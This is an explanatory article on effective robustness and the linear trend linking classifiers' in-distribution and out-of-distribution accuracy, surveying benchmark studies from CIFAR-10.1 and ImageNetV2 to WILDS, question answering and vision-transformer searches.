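# Effective robustness and the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

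## What is measured when models are tested on shifted data

Effective robustness measures how well a classifier (a program that assigns labels to inputs such as photographs) performs on data unlike its training data, after accounting for its accuracy on familiar data. When researchers test many classifiers on two test sets, one that resembles the training data and one that does not, and plot each classifier's two accuracies against each other, the points often fall close to a straight line. The line shows roughly what accuracy to expect on the unfamiliar data given a classifier's ordinary accuracy, and effective robustness is the classifier's height above that line. Most of the work concerns image classification, and its practical motivation is that classifiers in use rarely receive data exactly like their training data. For example, a camera moves to another forest, or a hospital stains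 its tissue slides differently.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a distribution, which determines how often each kind of example appears. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a model labels correctly. Held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training data but were not used in training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of examples from a different distribution that the model labels correctly.

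CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later re-collection of it, are an example of an original and a shifted test set. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its makers chose them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for some 75,000 nouns. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) repeated this selection in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*. They identified the keyword behind each CIFAR-10 image, such as "stealth bomber" for some of the airplanes, and kept the same mix of keywords. One author picked candidates under the original labelling instructions, another filtered them, and the team removed near-duplicates of the old images. The resulting test set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images. A ResNet, a standard type of image-recognition network,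 scored 93.5% on the old test set (its ID accuracy) and 85.2% on the new one (its OOD accuracy).

Accuracy can drop eight points even on pictures from the same source, chosen by the same rules. A follow-up paper, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), splits such a drop into three parts. The first is sampling error, which for 2,000 images amounts to a point or two either way. The second is overfitting to the old test set. Researchers had tuned their models against the same 10,000 images for years, so the old scores may be too high. The third is a real difference between the distributions. The newest and highest-scoring models lost the least (the best fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%), whereas they should have lost the most if tuning had caused the drop. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop mainly to the difference in distributions,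 though they could not rule out a loss from overfitting that affects every model equally.

A small change in how test images are selected can shift the distribution. For ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the same group built three new test sets from one pool of correctly labelled candidates. The sets differed only in how often online workers had matched each image to its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for the set with the closest match rate to the original, and 2.1 points higher for the set of images that workers matched most often. OOD accuracy is therefore always accuracy on a particular dataset other than the original, and a model has a separate OOD accuracy for each such dataset.

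### Kinds of shift

CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, a re-collected ImageNet test set, are dataset reproductions, which repeat the original collection process as closely as possible, so any resulting shift is unintended. In synthetic corruption, the tester deliberately alters existing test images by a known recipe, adding noise, blur, simulated fog, JPEG compression or adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes computed to fool the model. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift synthetic if someone has modified the images to test robustness and natural if the images are unmodified, so reproductions count as natural. The distinction matters because robustness to corruptions did not reliably predict robustness to natural shifts.

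Other natural shifts occur when the test data come from a new place, time or institution. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses several from the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020). In one, the training data are satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and the test images date from 2016 to 2018. In another, the test photographs come from wildlife cameras at locations absent from the training set. In a third, the test images are tissue slides from a hospital that is absent from the training set and follows different staining and imaging protocols.

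In a subpopulation shift nothing new appears at all. Training and test data contain the same groups, and only the proportions change. *WILDS* writes the two distributions as mixtures:

P_train = Σ q_train(d) · P_d

P_test = Σ q_test(d) · P_d

The sum runs over the groups d. P_d is the distribution of examples within group d, which is the same in both lines, and q(d) is that group's share of the data. When the test data come from a group absent from the training data, as with the unseen hospital, researchers call this domain generalization instead.

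The mixture of groups in a test set also determines how much each group counts toward accuracy. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *On the nonlinear correlation of ML performance between data subpopulations*, train on data with 90% from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, and test on an even split. ID accuracy is then 0.9 times majority accuracy plus 0.1 times minority accuracy, while OOD accuracy is the average of the two. Suppose one model scores 95% on the majority and 55% on the minority, which gives it an ID accuracy of 91% and an OOD accuracy of 75%. A second model scores 94% and 64%. Its ID accuracy is also 91%, because the one-point loss on the majority cancels the nine-point gain on the minority, but its OOD accuracy is 79%.

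Models often do poorly on minority groups because of a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that helps on the training distribution and can fail elsewhere. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset available with *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), along with scripts for changing its backgrounds and group sizes. It combines photographs of birds with backgrounds from another collection, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Most landbirds in the training set appear over land and most waterbirds over water, so a model can classify most of the training images correctly from the background alone. A model that does this will tend to misclassify the two minority groups, landbirds over water and waterbirds over land.

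The drop in accuracy can be large. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), a model trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM), ordinary training that minimizes average loss on the training data, had 98.1% accuracy when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted as in training. Its accuracy was 88.1% when they were weighted equally and 70.7% on the worst combination, a figure called worst-group accuracy. That last figure varies a good deal between set-ups, and *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 60% accuracy on the minority for ordinary training. Liang and colleagues point out that models can also do poorly on rare groups when there is no spurious correlation.

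### One dot per model

In the standard experiment, Miller and colleagues train many models on one distribution, varying the architecture, the amount of data, the length of training and the random seed. They score every model on an ID and an OOD test set, then plot each model as a dot, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. A model that lost no accuracy under the shift would fall on the diagonal. The diagonal is a fair target for natural shifts as long as people have checked the labels. Humans, for example, do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues limit themselves to test sets of that kind. Models mostly fall below the diagonal, often in a very thin band.

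R² measures how closely the dots follow the fitted line. It is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared vertical distances from the line to the summed squared distances from the average. R² is 1 when every dot lies on the line and 0 when the line predicts no better than the average. High values are easy to get in these studies because the models range from very weak to very strong, and almost any sensible line will separate the two ends. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, fitted a line to 66 ImageNet models with accuracies from 21% to 83%. R² was 0.988, yet one model lay 4.4 points off the line. That is more than any gain in effective robustness that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2 among their 204 models.

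The fit with the 4.4-point miss used raw percentages. Most studies first stretch both axes, usually with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹. This is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and it converts an accuracy to the point on the bell curve's horizontal axis with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The ten points from 89% to 99% span 1.10 units on the new scale, compared with 0.25 for the ten from 50% to 60%.

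One reason to use probit axes is that a straight line on raw axes can predict accuracies below 0% or above 100%. Recht and colleagues summarized their CIFAR-10 results as new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%, which gives a negative accuracy for any model below 43% on the old test set. The other reason is that a line fits better on probit axes. The R² for the 66 ImageNet models rises to 0.998, and the largest error shrinks to no more than about a point. Some groups prefer the logit, ln(a / (1 − a)) for an accuracy a, which has a very similar shape. Neither transform is the only way to fit the data well. Mania and Sra got an R² of 0.997 on raw axes using a line with one kink.

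### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to separate robustness from accuracy. In the notation of Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

where acc_in and acc_out are its ID and OOD accuracies and β is the baseline, a function that turns an ID accuracy into the OOD accuracy one would expect. To get β, researchers fit a straight line to the transformed accuracies of a set of baseline models and convert the line back to percentages. With the probit that gives β(x) = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(x) + b), with slope a and intercept b. The fitting happens in probit units and the subtraction in ordinary percentage points.

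In an invented example, the baseline has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.4, and a model has 80% ID accuracy. The probit of 0.80 is 0.84. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.4 gives 0.36, and Φ(0.36) is about 0.64, so the baseline prediction is 64%. If the model scores 70% on the shifted data, it has about 6 points of effective robustness. The table gives the same baseline at other accuracies. For comparison, its last column shows a straight line on raw axes, drawn through the baseline's values at 60% and 90%.

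| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Drop in points | OOD divided by ID | Prediction of raw straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 17 | 0.72 | 43% |
| 80% | 64% | 16 | 0.80 | 66% |
| 90% | 77% | 13 | 0.86 | 77% |
| 98% | 93% | 5 | 0.95 | 87% |

Raw OOD accuracy reflects both a model's in-distribution accuracy and its effective robustness. Taori and colleagues compare a model that goes from 80% to 75% under a shift with one that goes from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy by one point, but it is about 1 point below the invented baseline, while the first is about 11 points above it. Comparing drops in accuracy doesn't isolate effective robustness either, because in the table the drop shrinks from 17 points to 5 among models that have no effective robustness.

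Andreassen and colleagues stress that a model can have high effective robustness and low OOD accuracy. A model with 60% ID and 53% OOD accuracy beats the invented baseline by 10 points, but a model on the baseline with 80% ID accuracy has 64% OOD accuracy and would be the better one to deploy. For this reason, Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc_out(f′) − acc_out(f), where f′ is a model after an intervention meant to make it more robust and f is the same model without it. An intervention that turned the 80/64 model into the 60/53 one would give it an effective robustness of +10 points and a relative robustness of −11.

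Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, gave variants of the ResNet-50 network an average effective robustness of 4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames. Conversely, an intervention that only moves a model up the line, say from 80% in-distribution and 64% out-of-distribution accuracy to 90% and 77%, has a relative robustness of 13 points and an effective robustness of zero. Taori and colleagues call an intervention useful only if both measures are positive.

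### What the value depends on

Effective robustness compares a model with other models, so it depends on which ones are chosen. Taori and colleagues fit β only to 78 models they call standard, which had no training data beyond the usual ImageNet set and no design feature aimed at robustness. Including models that lie above the line would have raised the line and lowered every model's effective robustness. In the invented example, moving the intercept from −0.4 to −0.3 raises the predicted OOD accuracy at 80% ID accuracy to about 68%, which reduces effective robustness from 6 points to 2. The baseline models also need to cover the range of accuracies being compared. Andreassen and colleagues, who follow models through training from low accuracy to high, added some weak classifiers to their baseline for CIFAR-10. When the models being compared have different training data, it is not obvious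 which test set counts as ID. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that this choice can reverse the ranking.

The axis transform matters most at the ends of the scale. A model with 98% ID and 93% OOD accuracy lies exactly on the invented probit baseline, but it would seem to have 6 points of effective robustness if measured against the raw straight line in the last column. Between 60% and 90%, the two baselines never differ by much more than 2 points, though many published gains are no bigger than that.

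For some test sets, a single straight line doesn't fit the trend even after the usual transforms. ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that point, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises by at least 8 percentage points for every point gained on ImageNet. They therefore fitted the baseline as two lines that meet at the ResNet-50's accuracy. A single line would have made some models look more robust and others less robust purely because of how the test images were selected.

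Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, uses "effective robustness" to mean OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and notes that this conflicts with the older definition. The ratio needs no baseline models, but it rises along the baseline, from 0.72 to 0.95 in the table, so it increases when a model becomes more accurate even if the model stays on the baseline. In Ponnock's experiments, the ratio rose with the length of training, with a correlation of 0.978. The correlation was negative when effective robustness was recomputed as height above a fitted baseline.

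## Evidence for the linear trend from surveys of trained models

The linear trend was discovered in a study of overfitting. In 2018, Recht and colleagues collected a new CIFAR-10 test set to check whether overfitting to the old one had inflated published scores. They tested 30 classifiers on the new images. Most were convolutional networks, the usual design for image recognition at the time, and a few were much simpler random-feature models, which compute random features of an image and train only a linear classifier on them. Every model lost accuracy, and most of the deep networks lost between 4 and 10 percentage points. But a model's old score closely predicted its new score, and the ranking hardly changed.

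In the linear fit, each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.62 ± 0.04 points on the new one. The best network was 3.6 points more accurate than a standard ResNet on the old test set and 7.8 points more accurate on the new one.

A year later Recht and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet with models from a decade of research. The accuracy of one method from before deep learning fell from 35.1% on the original test set to 24.1% on the new one. AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the top scorer on the original test set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Drops across all the models ranged from 11 to 14 points, and the line relating new accuracy to original accuracy had a slope of 1.11. The group's other two ImageNet test sets, which were easier, also gave good linear fits, though the choice of images shifted the line.

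Some models with similar accuracy ranked differently on the new test sets. The ImageNet model that ranked fourth on the old images, 0.4 points behind the leader, came first on the new ones, and the old leader came third. On CIFAR-10, adding Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, to one strong network raised its accuracy by 0.12 points on the old test set and about 1.5 points on the new one. The new set has only 2,000 images, so the larger gain could be partly luck. Still, the trend was clearly more reliable for comparing a 2012 network with a 2018 one than for ranking two models from the same year.

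### A survey of 204 ImageNet models

These first test sets were near-copies of the originals, and the line might have been peculiar to them. Taori and colleagues collected 204 trained ImageNet models and ran them under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. Besides the 78 standard models that set the baseline, the collection had 86 models with some feature meant to make them robust and 30 trained on much more data. (That breakdown accounts for 194 of the 204.)

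The linear trend also fit well on test sets other than ImageNetV2. R² was 1.00 after rounding on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 on a set of frames from ImageNet videos. It fell to 0.83 on frames from a second video collection. Taori and colleagues suggest that this collection's categories match ImageNet's poorly. Both video test sets are small, with 1,109 and 2,530 images.

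The 86 robust models were a harder test of the trend because their designers were trying to improve on ordinary training, but most still fell near the line on these datasets. Many resisted the synthetic changes they were built for, but across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Some models trained on far more data were a percentage point or two above the line.

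ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, was an exception to the finding that robustness methods leave models on the line. A model trained with a combination of two data-augmentation methods, which alter training images to add variety, had 11.2 points of effective robustness on it. One adversarially trained model had 22.7 points and beat the same model without adversarial training by 5.7 points. The finding therefore depends on the shift, and it is firmest for shifts where the new images are still ordinary photographs.

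In a small experiment, Taori and colleagues also retrained models on as little as 1/32 of the ImageNet training images, or on as few as 125 of the 1,000 classes. This changed the models' accuracy but not their effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

### More than 3,000 models on one plan

Earlier evidence came mostly from convolutional networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, often models that other people had trained for their own purposes. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models themselves. For each pair of distributions, they trained models on one, tested them on both, and plotted the two accuracies on probit axes.

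The survey included about 100,000 measurements of accuracy, counting those from snapshots saved partway through training. The models included convolutional networks and much older methods: nearest neighbours, which labels an image by the most similar training images; random forests, which let many decision trees vote; and support vector machines and logistic regression, which draw boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-10 and related datasets, the older methods fell on the same line as the networks, which suggests that the trend is not specific to deep networks.

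The table gives the main results. In YCB-Objects, the model must work out an object's position and orientation in computer-rendered scenes. FMoW-WILDS is the satellite-image task, and iWildCam-WILDS is the wildlife-camera task.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² on probit axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the first re-collection | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second re-collection by other people | 1,060 | 0.997 |
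| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes but pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, also from ImageNet, nine shared classes | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | Same objects on different background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
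| FMoW-WILDS | Later years, accuracy in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained models | Cameras absent from the training data | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | Cameras absent from the training data | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is perhaps the most surprising. The test images are several years newer than the training images, and the OOD score is a model's lowest accuracy across five world regions, generally in Africa. Both changes could have hurt some kinds of model much more than others. Miller and colleagues still found an R² of at least 0.98 with either worst-region or average accuracy, though they excluded models with less than 10% ID accuracy, which added noise.

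The wildlife result is weaker. Models pretrained on ImageNet fell on a different line from models trained from scratch, and for the second group the ID score explained only about half of the variation in the OOD score. Some of the remaining variation may be measurement error, because the score is macro F1, an average over species that weights rare and common species equally, and many species have ten or fewer test images. Miller and colleagues drew error bars to allow for this. In the runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the bars of every model trained from scratch except AlexNet reached the line. These results are consistent with a straight line, but with such wide error bars they would also be consistent with many other shapes.

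### Changing how a model is trained

A newer network typically has a better architecture, a longer training run and more careful tuning, so researchers cannot tell from a survey of trained models which of these keeps it on the line. Miller and colleagues therefore varied these factors separately on CIFAR-10. They used ridge regression (a linear method applied directly to the pixels), a random-feature model and a ResNet, which have low, middling and high accuracy respectively.

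They first varied the hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training. For the ResNet they tried depths from 18 to 101 layers, learning rates (the size of each training step) from 0.00001 to 10, and weight decay from 0.00001 to 100,000. For the random-feature model they tried from 1 to 16,384 features. Many of these settings are very poor, which is useful here because they produce badly trained versions of good architectures. To vary training time, they tested the ResNets after each of 350 epochs, or passes through the training data. To vary training-set size, they retrained all three types on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 images.

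Each change moved models along the existing line, with an R² of 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2 in all three experiments. A ResNet trained on too little data and a well-tuned random-feature model with the same ID accuracy will therefore have about the same OOD accuracy. The same pattern held on CINIC-10 and the foggy images. On the satellite data, R² stayed above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for accuracy in the worst region.

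These experiments are stronger evidence than the surveys of published models because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect on both accuracies. If more data of the same kind and longer training only move a model along the line, neither will close the gap between ID and OOD accuracy faster than ID accuracy predicts. However, the experiments cover few model types and a narrow set of changes. Pretraining on other data left models on the line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, but not for the wildlife camera images.

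### Shifts that break the line

The linear trend fails most clearly in the same study on Camelyon17, a tissue-slide task in which the model predicts whether a small patch contains tumour. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%, so choosing a model by ID accuracy could have led to either extreme. The linear fit had an R² of 0.40.

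Miller and colleagues tested several possible causes of the weak linear fit. Averaging each model over ten training runs, to reduce chance differences between runs, still left R² at 0.39. With ImageNet pretraining, R² was lower, at 0.05. Stopping each run at its best ID accuracy and then averaging raised R² to 0.77. Randomly altering the colours of the training images, to imitate differences in staining between hospitals, also raised it to 0.77, and to 0.95 with averaging. But all the models trained with altered colours had high ID accuracy, so it is unclear whether weaker models would have followed the same line.

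The test set could also explain the scatter in Camelyon17. Its 85,054 patches all come from ten slides at one hospital. Patches from the same slide look alike, so a model that misclassifies one will probably misclassify thousands. To test whether such repetition could weaken the linear trend, Miller and colleagues built artificial test sets of airplanes and cats from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They took a few photographs per class and filled each set up to 10,000 images with altered copies. The linear fit was very poor with one or two photographs per class and much better with 100 or 500, with R² rising from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set weakened the fit much less, and R² was still 0.89 with two source photographs per class. Repetitive test data can therefore produce scatter like Camelyon17's, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so there.

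Artificial corruptions also gave mixed results. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. For eight of them, including fog, snow, frost and one type of blur, the linear fit had an R² of 0.94 or higher. Several others showed no linear trend. Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel, was among the worst, with an R² of 0.44 in one test, although the fit was much better for noise with the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images. Many corruptions with a poor linear fit for CIFAR-10 models had a better fit for ImageNet models, and Miller and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

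The visible size of a shift is a poor guide to whether the linear trend will hold. The trend holds on CINIC-10, where every picture is replaced with one from another source, but not when Gaussian noise is added to the original pictures.

The wildlife data show that the choice of ID test set also affects the correlation. An earlier version of iWildCam-WILDS divided the photographs from each training camera at random between training and ID testing. Wildlife cameras shoot in bursts, so near-identical frames of one animal often ended up in both sets. A later version divided the photographs by date. Both versions tested OOD performance on cameras absent from the training data, but the correlation was far weaker with the random split. The pretrained models had similarly high ID scores but very different OOD scores, so they formed an almost vertical band on the plot. Some training settings also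 differed between the two experiments, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause. If they are right, the linear trend can be missing even when models do not respond erratically to a shift, because near-copies of training photographs in the ID test set may inflate ID scores.

The linear trend is also less reliable for very weak models. When Miller and colleagues added simple methods such as random forests to the ImageNet collection, these models fell fairly near the line on ImageNetV2 but not on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A or one of the video datasets. Extending a line from strong networks down to weak classifiers, or the reverse, therefore means relying on a fit that nobody has checked in that range.

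### Text and tables

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of the linear trend outside images. It used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which a model reads a Wikipedia passage and marks the words that answer a question. Models are scored by F1, which measures how much the marked words overlap with a correct answer. The team built four new test sets of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, one each from other Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They kept the original instructions to crowd workers and matched passage lengths so that little besides the source of the text would change. They then ran more than 100 models from the public SQuAD leaderboard.

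| New test set | Average change for models (F1 points) | Average change for humans (F1 points) | Slope of line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | about 1.5 either way | not compared here | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | −3.8 | −0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | −14.0 | −2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | −17.4 | −3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The human scores come from the researchers, who each practised on 500 questions and then answered about 1,000 from each test set. Their small drops in score suggest that the Reddit and Amazon questions are not inherently much harder. The models' scores dropped far more, and the linear fit was weaker where the drop was larger. An R² of 0.89 is still high, but these models span years of rapid progress, so even with that R², models with similar SQuAD scores could still differ noticeably on Amazon reviews.

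In later work on text, the trend is not always linear. For *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built BOSS, a benchmark of five language tasks, and fine-tuned language models. As in-distribution performance improved, OOD performance followed a straight line on some pairs of datasets and a line with a bend on others. Sometimes it fell before rising, forming a V.

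Studies of tabular data, such as census or hospital records, disagree about the linear trend. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift with TableShift*, compared many methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks and reported a linear trend. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested about 86,000 model configurations on the five datasets in their WhyShift collection and found that ID accuracy sometimes predicted OOD accuracy poorly.

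The disagreement probably comes from the kind of shift. In WhyShift, the relation between the features and the label often changes from place to place, so two people with the same recorded age, job and schooling have different chances of a high income in different states. No single rule is then right in both states, and a model that fits the first state more closely may be no more accurate in the second. This is rarer with photographs, because a picture of a truck should be labeled "truck" in any test set. The image surveys therefore give little reason to expect a linear trend in tabular data unless one knows that the relation between features and label has not changed.

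### Models with nearly equal accuracy

A large recent survey seems at first to contradict the older ones. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested 3,000 vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Their benchmark, OoD-ViT-NAS, covers eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches, corrupted images and AI-generated images. They concluded that the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is "not very high" and that ID accuracy might not be a very good indicator of OOD accuracy.

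The design of the survey explains much of this. Training 3,000 transformers separately would be very expensive, so Ho and colleagues used three existing supernets, large networks that contain many smaller ones. From each they cut out 1,000 smaller networks and kept the weights. Within a supernet these networks are almost equally good. Their ImageNet accuracies span 1.06 points in the smallest supernet, 2.25 in the middle one and 0.56 in the largest, whereas the models of Recht and colleagues ranged from 21% to 83%. For a model near 80% accuracy, ImageNet's 50,000 test images fix the score only to within about 0.35 points either way, which is wider in total than the whole range in the largest supernet. (The noise in comparisons between models is smaller, since they all see the same images.)

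Ho and colleagues also used a different measure, Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that keep the same order on both test sets minus the share that swap. τ gives a pair of models 0.05 points apart as much weight as a pair 2 points apart, and it doesn't measure how close the models lie to a line. Even on ImageNetV2, where R² exceeds 0.99, the leading models changed places.

Still, the narrow range does not fully explain the result. In the smallest supernet, accuracy on ImageNet-D, the set of generated pictures, varied by 9.79 points among networks that differ by barely one point on ImageNet. Some of that variation could reflect a steep line, since ImageNet-D contains only the pictures that were hardest for models, and ImageNet-A, another set selected for difficulty, has a slope of at least 8 above its bend. But if a steep line were the only cause, the networks would rank in the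 same order on both datasets, and the modest correlations suggest that they did not. The correlation was highest on ImageNet-P, where the changes to the images are mildest.

Ho and colleagues also tested selecting networks by ID accuracy. They divided one supernet's networks into 30 size brackets and took the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy from each. These networks were generally not the best on the shifted data.

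They trace part of the variation to the embedding dimension, the number of values the network uses to represent each patch. In a separate test, they trained standard transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. Raising the dimension from 768 to 840 lifted accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.6% to 48.3%, while adding layers lowered it to 37.8%. The comparison lists only OOD accuracies, so the wider network may just have gained ID accuracy too and moved up the line. If its ID accuracy stayed level, architecture matters more than the earlier surveys implied.

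The newer evidence, from OoD-ViT-NAS, covers too narrow a range of accuracies to confirm or overturn the trend over a wide range. It does weigh against using ID accuracy to choose among models whose ID accuracies are nearly equal, a choice that people deploying a model often face.

### The limits of a survey

All of these studies sample the models that people happen to train. Leaderboard entries borrow architectures and training recipes from each other, and the 1,060 CIFAR-10 models in the largest survey include many variants of the same few dozen designs. Recht and colleagues noticed that the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 shared many of their errors. A thousand such models are therefore far weaker evidence for the linear trend than a thousand independent ones would be, and they provide little evidence about whether a new kind of model would follow it.

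Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of an ordinary classifier's answers with random guesses easily moves it off the line. Suppose a ten-class model has 90% ID and 77% OOD accuracy, which puts it on the invented baseline from the previous section. If it guesses at random half the time, its accuracies fall to 50% and 43.5%. The baseline predicts about 34.5% OOD accuracy at that point, so the model now has 9 points of effective robustness. This model isn't useful, but it shows that the line depends on how people train models and is not a mathematical necessity.

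Miller and colleagues' main claim is a conjecture that, for particular shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, ID accuracy determines OOD accuracy to within one percentage point. They limit the conjecture to models trained by empirical risk minimization on the original distribution. They suspect that it may hold for every useful model trained only on ID data, but they could not find a satisfactory way to define "useful".

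The correlation also does not establish that higher ID accuracy causes higher OOD accuracy. Researchers can change a model's ID accuracy only indirectly, by changing the data, the architecture or the length of training, and these changes affect OOD accuracy too. The experiments on CIFAR-10 show that several common changes raise both accuracies, but other changes might not. For example, a wildlife classifier could learn to recognize each camera from its background and predict the animals that usually appear there. This would improve its accuracy on new photographs from the cameras it was trained on, but would not help with photographs from a new camera.

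## Which training data lifts models above the line

Training on data from other distributions sometimes moves a model off the line, whereas more data from the same distribution only moves it along the line. Developers often pretrain a network on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for a specific task. Researchers still use "ID accuracy" for accuracy on the task's own test set, even though pretrained models have also learned from other data and, in some experiments, were never trained on the task.

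On CIFAR-10, the satellite images and the wildlife photographs, Miller and colleagues compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained from scratch. Pretraining raised both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on all three tasks, but it moved networks to a different line only on the wildlife photographs, where the line also seemed to depend on the weight decay used in fine-tuning. One conjecture is that the variety of viewpoints in ImageNet might help a network with photographs from an unfamiliar wildlife camera. Satellite images are all taken from directly above, so that variety would help little there. The study didn't test this, and its comparison can't separate the effect of viewpoint from the effects of other differences between ImageNet and the task data.

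The same team also tested ImageNet models without fine-tuning. ImageNet's classes cover the ten in CIFAR-10, so an ImageNet classifier can label CIFAR-10 pictures if it is restricted to the matching classes, a method called zero-shot prediction. The zero-shot models formed their own linear trend, closer to the diagonal of equal accuracy but still below it. They had never trained on CIFAR-10, so their training gave them no advantage on its test set over the re-collected one. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and the rest from new images that are harder for current models, though not for people.

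### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Zero-shot models lie above the line, while many fine-tuned models lie on it. To study what happens in between, Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning. They used six standard networks pretrained on ImageNet, along with Big Transfer (BiT) networks pretrained on ImageNet, its larger version ImageNet-21k, or JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images.

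The pretrained networks' effective robustness generally rose to a peak, then faded as training converged. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point. The pattern held across architectures, learning rates and two loss functions, whether the team retrained the whole network or only its last layer. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had fallen to zero. One network tested on all three shifts still had some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and the researchers do not know why.

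Effective robustness fell while both accuracies were still rising, because OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline predicts for the gain in ID accuracy. Stopping training when effective robustness peaked would have given a model with higher effective robustness but lower accuracy on both test sets.

Peak effective robustness grew with the share of JFT used for pretraining, up to about 32 million images, and then levelled off, perhaps because the number of training steps was fixed. It was also generally higher after pretraining on JFT than on ImageNet, although the smallest BiT network was an exception. Adding a round of training on ordinary ImageNet between ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about one percentage point. These comparisons suggest that both the size and the variety of the data matter, but the datasets differ in many ways, and only the JFT subsets come close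 to varying size alone.

At the peak, the networks also made different mistakes from ordinary networks. Every model in the comparison collection misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet test images. A BiT network pretrained on JFT got 237 of these images right (about 10%), across 198 classes. The researchers looked through all 237 and found no pattern.

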